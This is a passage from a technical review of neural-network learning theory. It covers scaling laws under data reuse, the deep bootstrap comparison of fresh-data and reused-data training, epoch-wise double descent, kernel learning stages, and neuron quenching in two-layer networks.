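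The $2b$ comes from modes that the model learns well but not perfectly. For an early mode, the fraction left unlearned is about $(k/n)^b$, so its squared error is of order $n^{-2b}$. This error sets the exponent only if the later modes hold almost nothing, which requires $a>2b+1$. Bordelon and colleagues note that natural data rarely satisfy this condition. Otherwise the unlearned modes dominate the error and the exponent is $a-1$.

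With $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$, the test-error floor falls as $n^{-0.5}$ with the number of examples $n$, and the error on infinite data falls as $t^{-0.4}$ with training time $t$. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the floor by about 0.71, and halving the floor takes four times as many examples. Halving the error on infinite data takes 5.7 times as much training time.

The finite-data run should leave the infinite-data curve roughly when the two mode counts are equal, $t^{1/b}=n$. This gives $t=n^b$, or about 430 for $n=128$. The estimate ignores all constant factors, which matter a good deal here. The next table includes them, using the model's equations for the final error with plentiful features and no label noise.

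| Examples $n$ | Test-error floor | Time when the infinite-data run reaches the same error | Rough estimate $n^b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 27 | 430 |
| 1,280 | 0.114 | 470 | 7,700 |
| 12,800 | 0.036 | 8,400 | 136,000 |

The run on 128 examples must have separated from the infinite-data curve by about $t=27$, about 16 times sooner than the rough estimate. The estimate's growth with $n$ is right, since ten times the data keeps the finite-data and infinite-data runs together about 18 times as long. The exponents are therefore more reliable than any particular time calculated from them.

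The power law also assumes clean labels. With label noise of variance $s^2$, Bordelon and colleagues' equations give an extra final error of about $(b-1)s^2$, which is $0.25s^2$ here and does not shrink as $n$ grows. In linear regression with a fixed number $d$ of directions, the error from fitted noise shrinks as $d/n$. But this model has infinitely many modes, so there are always some that the data barely determine, and training can fit noise into them. If such a model is trained to the end on noisy labels, its test error levels off as $n$ grows. Avoiding this requires early stopping or weight decay.

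The exponents for $n$ and $m$ are equal in this model, but not in general. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) analyses random feature models with sparse underlying features, meaning that most are absent from any one input. In these models the error falls faster with the number of parameters than with the number of examples, and the two exponents differ by a factor that depends on the sparsity. Computer experiments over a wide range of both sizes agreed with the predicted exponents.

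### How the gap between training and test error builds up

Every time training reuses an example, it lowers the error on that example a little more than it lowers the error on a new one. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the error on a training example, and $\Delta_{\text{new}}(t)$ the error that the model would make on the same example if it had never trained on it. The mean-field equations connect the two:

$$\Delta(t)=\Delta_{\text{new}}(t)-\frac1n\int_0^t\rho(t,t')\,\Delta(t')\,dt'.$$

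The integral adds up the example's own past influence. At each earlier time $t'$, the example pulled the model towards its label in proportion to its error, and the response function $\rho(t,t')$ is the part of that pull that remains at time $t$. Early in training, $\rho(t,t')$ is about $\sum_k\lambda_k\exp(-\lambda_k(t-t'))$, so the pull fades faster in modes with larger $\lambda_k$.

Moving the integral to the other side, squaring and averaging over examples gives the generalisation gap:

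$$R-\hat R_n=\frac2n\int_0^t\rho(t,t')\,C(t,t')\,dt'+\frac1{n^2}\int_0^t\!\!\int_0^t\rho(t,t')\,\rho(t,s')\,C(t',s')\,dt'ds',$$

where $C(t,t')$ is the average over the training set of the product of an example's errors at times $t$ and $t'$. In words, the gap is the accumulated effect that the examples have had on their own errors, and it depends on the whole history of the run.

At first the gap between training and test error is proportional to $t/n$. For $n=128$ it is about 0.02 at $t=0.1$, when the test error is 2.4, and doubling $n$ halves it. The difference in test error between the reused-data and infinite-data runs grows as $t^2/n$, as in linear regression, so training error falls below test error before reusing data raises the test error much. Bordelon and colleagues found the $1/n$ behaviour early in training for all values of the exponents $a$ and $b$.

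Later in training, the dependence on $n$ changes with the task. If $m>n$, the training error goes to zero exponentially fast while the test error stays at its floor. The gap between them then equals the floor, which falls only as $n^{-0.5}$ in the example. If $m<n$, the network cannot fit every example, and without label noise the final training error is $(1-m/n)^2$ times the final test error. A network with 64 features and 128 examples therefore finishes with a training error a quarter of its test error.

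This makes it risky to extrapolate from short runs. Early in training, doubling the data halves the extra test error that comes from having finite data, but at the end of training it removes only 29%.

### Why fresh data removes the bottleneck

If each batch is new, its examples have not influenced the current weights, so the integral above vanishes. In the equations that Bordelon and colleagues derive for this case, only $t$ and $m$ limit the test error, not the number of examples. As in the deep linear networks above, small batches add noise but do not create a floor on the test error.

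A run without a data bottleneck can still use more examples than it needs. With one fresh example per step and a fixed step size, $n$ examples last for a training time proportional to $n$, so the time bottleneck gives an error of order $n^{-(a-1)/b}$, or $n^{-0.4}$ in the example. Reusing the same examples until the error settles gives an error of order $n^{-0.5}$. Halving the error therefore takes 5.7 times as many examples with fresh examples and four times as many with reuse. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) starts from this problem and cites earlier work in which a single pass needs more examples than necessary on a class of regression problems and several passes fix this.

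Reusing examples stops lowering the test error once the number of distinct examples becomes the bottleneck. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyzes one such case in linear regression. For a dataset of $n$ examples, repeated examples lower the error as much as new ones until the number of passes reaches a power of $\log n$, after which further passes leave the error essentially unchanged. The useful number of passes in this case therefore grows with the dataset, but only slowly. The report later covers experiments that test how much repetition helps language models trained on real text.

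### Wider networks need enough data

In this model, a wider network trained on fresh data learns faster and has a lower error floor. But in Bordelon and colleagues' calculations with limited data ($n=128$), adding features speeds up training and lowers the final error only up to a point. Each further increase helps less, because the error is approaching a floor set by the examples, which no number of features can lower.

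They trained transformers, the standard architecture for text, on Wikipedia articles at several widths. With 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) before any text was repeated, test loss fell steadily as width increased. With a subset of 5 million tokens, the wider models could overfit, and some ended with a higher test loss than narrower ones.

The simple model can also reproduce this reversal when all modes have equal variance and training runs for a long time. As in Advani and colleagues' random-feature experiments, greater width no longer raises the test error if each run stops when its test error is lowest.

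In the theory, averaging the predictions of several networks, known as ensembling, reduces only one of two kinds of error. Networks with different random mixtures make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels those. But every narrow network misses roughly the same late modes, so the average misses them too. With ample data and a fixed amount of computing, one larger network therefore beats several small ones. When data are scarce and $m>n$, the shortage of examples causes most of the missing modes, and in the equal-variance version an infinite ensemble matches an infinitely wide network.

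*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to small batches and many epochs over the same data. It finds that ensembling reduces the late rise in test error and gives a lower loss for the same training budget. The ensemble members all train on the same dataset, so some of that rise must come from each network's own random features and could be avoided without new examples.

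### What changes when the network learns features

The results so far assume fixed features. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, let training change them. Their network still starts with $m$ random mixtures of the modes, but a second set of trainable weights can recombine and rescale those mixtures. A single parameter sets how fast the features change, and setting it to zero gives the random feature model.

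In this model, training to the end on $n$ reused examples still gives an error of order $n^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)}$, so the data exponent does not change. The network can recombine its features, but $n$ examples determine only about $n$ modes, and the error comes from the modes beyond them.

The time exponent improves if the task is hard. Let $\beta=(a-1)/b$ be the time exponent of the lazy model. A task is hard if $\beta<1$, in which case the sum of the squared target weights $w_k^2$ is infinite. The output weights must then keep growing to fit more and more modes. In a network with two trainable layers, larger weights in one layer mean larger gradients in the other, so learning speeds up as training goes on.

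The new exponent, $\chi$, follows from a consistency argument. If the error falls as $t^{-\chi}$, the model's equations give a learning speed that grows as $t^{1-\chi}$, so by time $t$ the network has made as much progress as a lazy one would have made by time $t^{2-\chi}$. The lazy error at that time is $t^{-\beta(2-\chi)}$, and this must equal $t^{-\chi}$. Solving $\chi=\beta(2-\chi)$ gives

$$\chi=\frac{2\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

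For very hard tasks, feature learning nearly doubles the lazy exponent. With $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$, it raises the exponent from 0.40 to 0.57, so halving the error on infinite data takes 3.4 times as much training instead of 5.7 times. For easy tasks, with $\beta>1$, the output weights settle at a finite size, and feature learning speeds up training by at most a constant factor.

On a fixed training set, the feature-learning network therefore reaches the same test-error floor as the lazy network, but sooner. Ignoring constants again, it starts to differ from its infinite-data counterpart at a time of order $n^{0.875}$ in the example, compared with $n^{1.25}$ for the lazy network. With a limited training set, a feature-learning network benefits less from long training than a lazy one, even though it's ahead for most of the run.

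Depth does not change the time exponent either, at least in linear networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2025 theory of deep linear networks covers power-law data as well as the equal-variance inputs discussed earlier. For hard tasks, it gives the same exponent, $2\beta/(1+\beta)$, in deeper networks as in the two-layer one. Simulations of fresh-data training with four hidden layers show the predicted speed-up.

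### How well the exponents hold in real networks

The random feature model predicts poorly for networks that learn features. Bordelon and colleagues measured the modes of a convolutional network that had to tell living things from objects in CIFAR-5M, a set of about 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They found $b$ close to 2 and $a$ close to 1.15. That implies a data exponent of 0.15, so halving the error would take about 100 times as many images. The theory described the linearised network well, but when they trained all the weights, test loss fell much faster with compute than the theory predicts. Recomputing the modes after training did not correct the prediction, because the features kept changing throughout the run.

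The feature-learning version does better. On 1 million synthetic handwritten digits, the measured lazy exponent of 0.3 gives a predicted time exponent of 0.46, which matched the loss curves. On CIFAR-5M, the loss followed the new exponent at first and then fell faster. A small transformer trained on web text improved at roughly twice the lazy rate early on, although the theory assumes squared error and the transformer used a different loss. These experiments test the time exponent, but none varied the size of a reused training set, so the only support for the unchanged data exponent is the model's equations.

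This result may not carry over to nonlinear networks, because the network in the follow-up model can recombine its starting features but never leaves the space they span. For this reason, *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) groups this work with the theory of linear networks and studies nonlinear ones, whose neurons can learn their own directions.

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) examines such a case. The target is itself a two-layer network, whose hidden features have output weights $v_i$ that fall as a power of $i$. In the paper's experiments, each feature that the trained network has learned adds an error of order $d/n$, and each feature it has missed adds about $v_i^2$. Learning feature $i$ therefore lowers the error only when $n$ exceeds roughly $d/v_i^2$. When the network has learned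 all the features, the error falls as $1/n$, much faster than the $n^{-0.5}$ of the example above. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, about 5% of the weakest features stayed unlearned even at large $n$, and the measured error fell more slowly than $1/n$.

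## How closely do real networks follow training on fresh data?

In the random feature model, a network trained on reused data tracks its infinite-data counterpart for a time, then levels off while the other keeps improving. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on more than 500 real image classifiers and found that the two runs stayed much closer than the networks' generalisation gaps would suggest.

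### Fresh-data error plus bootstrap error

The usual way to study test error is to split it into training error and the generalisation gap. A large network can bring its training error to zero, and then the gap is the whole test error, so the split explains nothing. Nakkiran and colleagues split it differently:

$$\text{TestError}(f_t)=\underbrace{\text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{fresh-data error}}+\underbrace{\text{TestError}(f_t)-\text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{bootstrap error}}.$$

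Here $f_t$ is the network after $t$ steps on $n$ reused examples, and $f_t^{\text{fresh}}$ is the same network after $t$ steps on fresh batches. The name comes from the bootstrap, a statistical method that simulates new draws from a population by resampling a single sample.

We learn nothing from the equation by itself, because it is true of any two runs. The claim is that the bootstrap error is small in realistic image classification. If so, a network's test error depends mainly on how fast it learns from fresh data.

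They measured both terms with the soft-error, which is one minus the probability a classifier gives the correct label after its last step, the softmax, turns its outputs into class probabilities. It equals the error rate of a classifier that samples its answer from those probabilities. They chose it partly because the gap between the runs is often smaller in soft-error, which calls for some caution. The better reason concerns noisy labels.

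Suppose 30% of cat photographs are labelled "dog" in both the training and test data. A network trained on fresh data learns to answer "cat" every time, so it disagrees with the labels on 30% of cats. A large network that has perfectly fitted its reused labels answers "dog" on about 30% of new cats, as Nakkiran and colleagues observed in an experiment with CIFAR-10. It therefore disagrees with the labels on $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=42\%$ of cats. This 12-point gap would remain however large the network and the training set became.

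The gap disappears when the two networks are compared by soft-error. The fresh-data network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, so its soft-error is $1-(0.7^2+0.3^2)=0.42$, the same as the other network's. On the image tasks, the gap in ordinary error was also fairly small, though less regular.

The comparison stops when the reused-data run reaches a training error of 1%. After that, the reused-data run's gradients are tiny and its test error barely changes, while the fresh-data run can keep improving. Without a stopping rule, a gap in test error would eventually appear in any task where more data helps. The claim therefore applies only while the reused-data run is still learning.

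### The image experiments

The fresh-data run needs far more images than CIFAR-10 has. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 6 million synthetic images from a diffusion model (an image generator) trained on CIFAR-10, and labeled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They used 5 million for training and the rest for testing. This is the CIFAR-5M dataset from the scaling-law experiments above. A network trained on 50,000 of the synthetic images classified 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the two sets are similar, though not identical.

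The two runs described earlier used these images. One trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 images, and the other made a single pass over 5 million. With 128 images per batch, each run took about 39,000 steps. The main example used an 18-layer convolutional network (a ResNet-18), a fully connected network and a vision transformer. For each network, the two runs had similar test soft-errors throughout training, even though the run that reused data had much lower training error.

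They then drew 500 convolutional networks at random from a standard family of designs, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights. At the end of training, the two runs were often within 3% of each other. The two runs also matched with other architectures, with initial step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and with the Adam optimiser. When they cut the step size abruptly partway through training, the test error dropped in both runs.

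The experiment on real photographs is weaker evidence. Nakkiran and colleagues took 155,000 pictures of hunting dogs and birds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The reused-data run trained on 10,000 of them for 120 epochs. A matching run on fresh data would have needed 1.2 million images, so the "fresh" run went through the full set almost eight times, randomly cropping and flipping the images so that the repeats differed. The final errors were close again, but the experiment compares a small training set with one about 15 times larger, not with a supply of fresh data.

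### More examples mostly buy more training time

The fresh-data run doesn't depend on $n$, so a larger training set can change only the run that reuses data. Nakkiran and colleagues found that with more images, the reused-data run takes longer to reach 1% training error and stays closer to the fresh-data curve until then. The longer training accounts for most of the improvement in test error.

Write $T(n)$ for the number of steps that the network needs to fit $n$ examples to 1% training error. The final test error is then roughly the fresh-data error after $T(n)$ steps:

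$$\text{final test error on } n \text{ examples}\;\approx\;\text{fresh-data error at step } T(n).$$

If the fresh-data error falls as a power of $t$ and $T(n)$ grows as a power of $n$, then the fresh-data error at time $T(n)$ falls as a power of $n$ whose exponent is the product of the other two. In the random feature example above, the error falls with exponent 0.4 in training time, and the time at which the runs separate grows with exponent 1.25 in $n$. Their product is 0.5, the exponent of the test-error floor.

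A small training set therefore hurts mostly because the network fits it too soon. *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Sedghi and Nakkiran, 2021) draws from this the practical rule that good design choices make a network learn quickly from fresh data and fit a reused training set slowly.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected network that can represent every function the convolutional one can. Both reached nearly zero error on 50,000 training images, but the convolutional network did much better on the test set. It also learned much faster on fresh data, where there is no training set to overfit, and each network's test error was nearly the same whether it trained on the fixed set or on fresh data. This suggests that the convolutional network did better because it learned faster, though people usually explain such results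 by saying that gradient descent favours better solutions in some architectures.

A small bootstrap error would also explain why engineers use the same architectures for small and huge datasets, since the network that learns fastest from a billion images should then also generalise well from 50,000. ResNet-101, for example, does well on both the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a billion Instagram images, although it can memorise only the smaller set.

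Pretraining, which means first training a network on a different large dataset, mostly speeds up learning on fresh data. One test used a transformer pretrained to generate images and then trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Starting from the end of pretraining rather than from an early checkpoint lowered the test error and sped up learning from fresh data. A vision transformer and a fully connected network pretrained on ImageNet behaved the same way.

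Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, works mainly by delaying when a network fits its training set. For ResNet-18, random crops and flips barely changed the fresh-data run but delayed when the reused-data run reached 1% training error. But the same crops and flips clearly worsened the fresh-data runs of a fully connected network and AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that a shifted image is effectively an unfamiliar input for these networks, which lack a layer that averages over the whole image.

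None of this explains why convolutional networks learn photographs quickly, but it lets us ask that question about fresh data, where there is no overfitting, instead of reused data. It also doesn't explain $T(n)$, which does depend on the training set.

### Where the gap opens

The two networks can have the same soft-error and still differ in test loss, which diverged sharply between the two ResNet-18 runs. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If that probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the soft-error only rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, but the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Training to convergence on reused data makes the weights grow without limit, so the network assigns extreme probabilities even when it is wrong. Fresh data keeps the probabilities more moderate. The experiments therefore support a claim about how often the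 networks are right, but not about how good their probabilities are.

The gap also widened when $n$ was small and when there was no data augmentation. Nakkiran and colleagues do not say how small $n$ must be in general, because they have no theory of how the bootstrap error depends on $n$, the task and the architecture.

"The Deep Bootstrap Framework" gives linear regression as a counterexample. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates, ten with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.1, and the target is the first coordinate. A linear model trained on fresh data learns the target exactly. With 20 training examples, gradient descent can't change the weights in 980 of the 1,000 directions, so the test error stays high and the bootstrap error is large.

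Nakkiran and colleagues then changed the target to the sign of the first coordinate and used 100 examples, and the two runs stayed close. A linear model can't represent a sign function. The best one, about $0.8x_1$, has a squared error of 0.36, and the fresh-data run soon stops improving near that error. So the bootstrap error can be small because reused data is a good substitute for fresh data, or because the fresh-data run has stopped improving for reasons unrelated to data. They saw similar behaviour in regression on real images of digits and clothes.

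### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

Another exception is epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during one training run. Nakkiran and a different group of co-authors had described it before the bootstrap experiments. Test error does not rise this way in fresh-data runs with small steps, so a large rise in the reused-data run creates a gap between the two runs' test errors.

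Linear regression can show how this happens. Suppose the inputs have 50 directions of variance 1, which together account for 1 unit of the target's variance, and one direction of variance 0.001, which accounts for another 0.5 units. There are 1,000 training examples, and the label noise has variance 10. If we treat the sample covariance as equal to the true covariance, the excess error starts at 1.5 and falls to 0.83 at $t=1.1$, as the model learns the 50 fast directions. It then climbs to 0.99 by about $t=6$, because the model fits noise in those directions. Over the next few thousand units of time, the model learns the slow direction and the error falls to 0.51. On infinite data, the error falls to zero without rising.

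Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, credit Pezeshki and colleagues with deriving this account for linear models. Heckel and Yilmaz proposed a version for deep networks, in which layers learn at different speeds and each has its own fall and rise. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) supports this version by citing their result that giving the layers different step sizes reduces double descent.

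Kubo and colleagues trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the labels at random. In the largest, with six hidden layers, the test loss fell for about 100 epochs while the network learned the correctly labelled images, rose until about epoch 7,000 as the network fitted the wrong labels, and then fell again. With four hidden layers the test loss didn't rise, and with two it rose but didn't fall again. All three networks ended up fitting the wrong labels equally well, so fitting the noise isn't enough to cause the second fall.

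In the deeper layers, the networks came to represent the wrongly labelled images differently from the correctly labelled ones, which might let a network memorise the errors without affecting its other answers. But the four-layer network separated the two groups about as well as the six-layer one and had no double descent, so the separation is not enough to explain double descent, though it may be necessary for it.

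Label noise is the usual cause of double descent. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), it disappeared when the experimenters removed the noise. Class imbalance may be another cause. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports that large classifiers trained on simulated particle collisions had epoch-wise double descent on 7 million events whose four classes were very unequal in size, but not on 800,000 balanced events. The paper's hypothesis is that the imbalance changes how fast the network learns different features. The two datasets also differ in size, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

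Noisy labels do not always make test error rise late in training either. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's cats-and-dogs experiment, large convolutional networks showed almost no late rise when trained with augmentation and a decaying step size, or when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars. But the experiment had no fresh-data run for comparison, and a flat test error can still be well above what training on fresh data would give.

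### Three stages in kernel training

A theory for one type of model explains how a network can fit its training set while its test error stays the same as on fresh data. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, study gradient flow with a kernel $H(x,x')$, the lazy-regime model of a very wide network. The inputs are random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, $f^*$ is the target function, and both runs start from zero:

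$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\mathbb E_z\bigl[H(x,z)(f^*(z)-f_t(z))\bigr]\ \text{(infinite data)},\qquad \frac{d\hat f_t(x)}{dt}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nH(x,x_i)(y_i-\hat f_t(x_i))\ \text{(finite data)}.$$

On a sphere, the kernel's eigenmodes are polynomials, and gradient descent learns the low-degree ones first. There are roughly $d^k$ independent polynomials of degree $k$, and their eigenvalues add up to a fixed amount, so each has an eigenvalue of order $d^{-k}$ and takes a time of order $d^k$ to learn. The infinite-data run therefore learns the linear part of the target at around $t=d$ and the quadratic part at around $t=d^2$, and hardly improves in between.

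The exact result concerns times and sample sizes that lie well between two whole powers of $d$:

$$d^{\,j}\ll t\ll d^{\,j+1},\qquad d^{\,k}\ll n\ll d^{\,k+1}.$$

In the limit of large $d$, the infinite-data run has learned every part of the target up to degree $j$, and the finite-data run has learned every part up to degree $j$ or $k$, whichever is smaller. The finite-data run's training error matches the infinite-data error while $t\ll n$ and is zero once $t\gg n$.

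Suppose that $d=400$ and $n=d^{1.5}=8{,}000$, as in the simulations that Ghosh and colleagues ran, and that the labels have no noise. One of their targets is a quadratic polynomial whose constant, linear and quadratic parts hold 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 of its squared size. The theory then gives these errors, ignoring constant factors in the times:

| Training time | Training error | Test error, finite data | Test error, infinite data |
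|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 400 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 400 to 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8,000 to 160,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| beyond 160,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

In what Ghosh and colleagues call stage one, before $t=n$, all three errors agree. In stage two, here from $t=8{,}000$ to $t=160{,}000$, the training error is zero but the two test errors still agree. Stage three begins when the infinite-data run learns the quadratic part, which 8,000 examples cannot determine.

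Stage two occurs because the parts of the kernel above degree $k$ mostly add to each training example's similarity to itself, as in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel, so the model can fit the training examples almost individually. The sum in the finite-data equation has a factor $1/n$, so this self-similarity takes time proportional to $n$ to remove the remaining error on each training example. Correcting one training example changes the prediction for a typical new input by an amount of order $d^{-(k+1)/2}$. The $n$ corrections have random signs, so their squared changes add up to about $n/d^{k+1}$, which is 0.05 in the numerical example and goes to zero as $d$ grows. In the same limit, the model can fit even label noise without raising the test error.

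Stage two or stage three can also be missing. There is no stage two if $n$ is close to an integer power of $d$, such as $d^2$, because the training error reaches zero just as the infinite-data run starts to learn the next part of the target. There is no stage three if the kernel cannot represent the rest of the target, because the infinite-data run then never improves further.

In the simulations at $d=400$, the steps were smoother than in the theory, but all three stages were visible. Ghosh and colleagues also trained random feature models with 400,000 neurons by ordinary small-batch gradient descent and got curves of the same shape.

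The theory supports the bootstrap result in an idealised case, but stage two depends on the infinite-data run pausing between degrees. With power-law eigenvalues, as in Bordelon and colleagues' model, that run doesn't pause, so the two runs separate gradually. The theory also leaves out the low-dimensional structure of real images. Ghosh and colleagues note that it omits feature learning too, and that it uses squared error, whereas most image classifiers use cross-entropy.

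### Slower training that generalises better

Ghosh and colleagues give an example where faster training goes with worse generalisation, the opposite of what the image experiments suggest. The target doesn't change when the coordinates of the input are shifted in a circle, so $(x_1,x_2,\dots,x_d)$ and $(x_2,\dots,x_d,x_1)$ have the same label. They compare a kernel that ignores this symmetry with one that builds it in by averaging the similarity over all $d$ shifts.

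The two kernels learn at the same speed on infinite data, but on a finite set the symmetric kernel behaves as if it had $d$ times as many examples, with every shifted copy of each input included. With 8,000 examples in 400 dimensions, that is 3.2 million examples, enough to learn the quadratic part of the target as well as the linear part. The symmetric kernel takes about 400 times as long as the ordinary kernel to fit the training set, but it ends with a lower test error.

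The example contradicts a common reading of stability theory, which favours short training because the theory bounds the generalisation gap by limiting how much any single training point can influence the model. It agrees with Sedghi and Nakkiran's rule, because the symmetric kernel learns no faster on fresh data and all of its advantage comes from fitting the training set slowly.

### Diffusion and language models

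The time scale proportional to $n$ that the theory predicts also appears in real networks. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a diffusion model with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. Training and test loss were almost indistinguishable for a time proportional to $n$. The generated faces stopped improving in quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the value of $n$. The model began to reproduce its training images only after about $300n$ steps, which is about 1.2 million steps for 4,096 photographs.

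Larger training sets delayed memorisation in proportion to $n$ even when every step used the whole set. In that case the model had seen every image equally often by a given step, whatever the size of the set, so the delay does not come only from seeing each image less often. Unlike in the kernel theory, the test loss rose after it separated from the training loss. Bonnaire and colleagues compared training loss with test loss and did not train a model on fresh data, so they did not measure the bootstrap error directly.

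Language models provide a more direct test, with less favourable results. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compares runs with the same total number of training tokens. For a model with 59 million weights, two epochs over 25 billion tokens gave a test loss of 1.0308, against 1.0296 for one epoch over 50 billion. With 32 epochs, the loss was 1.4 times the fresh-data value for the smallest model (31 million weights) and 3.8 times for the largest (472 million). The image classifiers went through their data 100 times with little penalty, but those results are for soft-error, with augmented images. The language-model results are for test loss, which had also diverged in the image experiments.

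In fine-tuning, the further training of an already capable model on a small specialised dataset, whether repeating data seems to help or hurt can depend on the measure. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies language models trained on long worked solutions. As the number of epochs grew, the loss on held-out solutions suggested overfitting, but accuracy on reasoning tests kept rising. Part of the reason may be that the models finished more of their answers, 89% after 32 epochs compared with 24% after one. The paper suggests that repetition mostly draws out skills the model already had from pretraining, in which case new examples would add little.

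## How does the number of examples change what each neuron does?

Two networks with the same test error can compute their outputs very differently. In a network of fifty neurons, each neuron might supply a fiftieth of the output, or two neurons might supply all of it. The size of the training set helps determine which of these happens.

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from small numerical experiments by Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics*. They trained two-layer networks, first on infinite data and then on training sets of a few hundred examples, and recorded every neuron's weights during training. The targets were made-up functions with exact formulas, and the labels had no noise.

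Their network has no factor in front of the sum:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(z,0).$$

The inputs lie evenly on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The input weight vectors start in random directions with length about 1, and the output weights start at zero. Starting the output weights at small random values of size $1/\sqrt m$ gave the same behaviour.

### Infinite data: random features first, then a few active neurons

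Simulating infinite data takes no data at all here. For inputs on a sphere, the average product of two neurons' outputs depends only on the lengths of their weight vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w'\cdot x)\bigr]\;\propto\;|w|\,|w'|\,\bigl(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\bigr).$$

The targets are sums or averages of such neurons, so the population risk is an explicit function of the weights, and gradient descent can use its gradient directly.

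Let $r(x)=f^*(x)-f(x)$ be the error that remains at input $x$. Up to a constant factor, gradient flow moves the two layers by

$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=\mathbb E\bigl[r(x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\bigr],\qquad \frac{dw_j}{dt}=a_j\,\mathbb E\bigl[r(x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x\bigr].$$

The second equation has an extra factor $a_j$. At the start $a_j=0$, so the input weights do not move. When an output weight has grown to 0.05, its neuron's input weights still move only about a twentieth as fast as the output weight. Early in training, the network therefore behaves like a random feature model, with fixed input weights and trainable output weights.

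The simplest target is a single neuron, $f^*(x)=\max(x_1,0)$. Ma and colleagues trained a network with $m=200$ neurons on it in $d=100$ input dimensions. The network's loss followed the random feature model's until the random feature model stopped improving. That model stopped because a constant plus a linear function makes up only about 82% of the target's mean squared size, and the rest is quadratic and higher terms. There are about 5,000 independent quadratic terms in 100 dimensions, and 200 fixed random neurons cannot isolate the one that matters.

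Then the two models began to behave differently. The network's loss kept falling while nearly all of its output weights shrank towards zero, and by the end only two of the 200 neurons contributed noticeably. Ma and colleagues call these two activated and the others quenched. A quenched neuron tends to stay quenched, because its tiny output weight leaves its input weights almost fixed, so it cannot turn towards a useful direction. Other random starts gave a different but always small number of active neurons, and an active neuron sometimes became quenched again.

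The gradient equations also determine how large an active neuron becomes. Multiplying the first equation by $a_j$ gives the same right-hand side as taking the dot product of the second with $w_j$, so $|w_j|^2-a_j^2$ stays constant during training, at its initial value of about 1. A neuron that produces the whole target must have $a_j|w_j|=1$, so $a_j=0.79$ and $|w_j|=1.27$. If two neurons each produce half the target, each reaches only $a_j=0.45$.

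Two active neurons can represent a one-neuron target exactly. If both point along the target direction, their sum is a single neuron, as in $\max(0.6x_1,0)+\max(0.4x_1,0)=\max(x_1,0)$. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports the same for a three-layer network with this activation function, where several neurons became large together but were functionally equivalent to one.

But infinite data does not guarantee a sparse solution. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, also use a one-neuron target and the population risk, but they fix every output weight at 1 and start the input weights very small. All the neurons then turn towards the target and grow together. Once they have turned, no neuron's component along the target direction is more than twice another's. Xu and Du prove that the loss of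 any such network with two or more neurons falls only as $t^{-3}$, whereas the loss of a single neuron falls exponentially. So whether the solution is sparse depends on how the two layers start and train, as well as on the data.

### Why the loss falls in steps

The second target is the average of $\max(b\cdot x,0)$ over all directions $b$ in the plane of the first two coordinates, which equals $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}/\pi$, a smooth cone. A few neurons can only form a cone with flat facets, and each additional neuron adds facets.

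With $m=100$ and $d=100$, the loss first followed the random feature model, as before. It then fell in steps, with long plateaus separated by short, sharp drops. At each drop, one or two previously inactive neurons suddenly grew. Ma and colleagues compared the solutions on three successive plateaus and found that the second had two more active neurons than the first, and the third had one more than the second.

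They explain the steps with a simplified set of equations, which they call the effective dynamics. It splits the neurons into an active group $A$ and a background group $B$. The active neurons follow the ordinary gradient flow. The background neurons' output weights are small and adjust much faster than their input weights, so at every moment they sit at the least-squares solution for whatever the active neurons have not yet explained:

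$$\{a_j^*\}_{j\in B}=\arg\min_{a}\;\mathbb E\Bigl(f^*(x)-f_A(x)-\sum_{j\in B}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\Bigr)^2,$$

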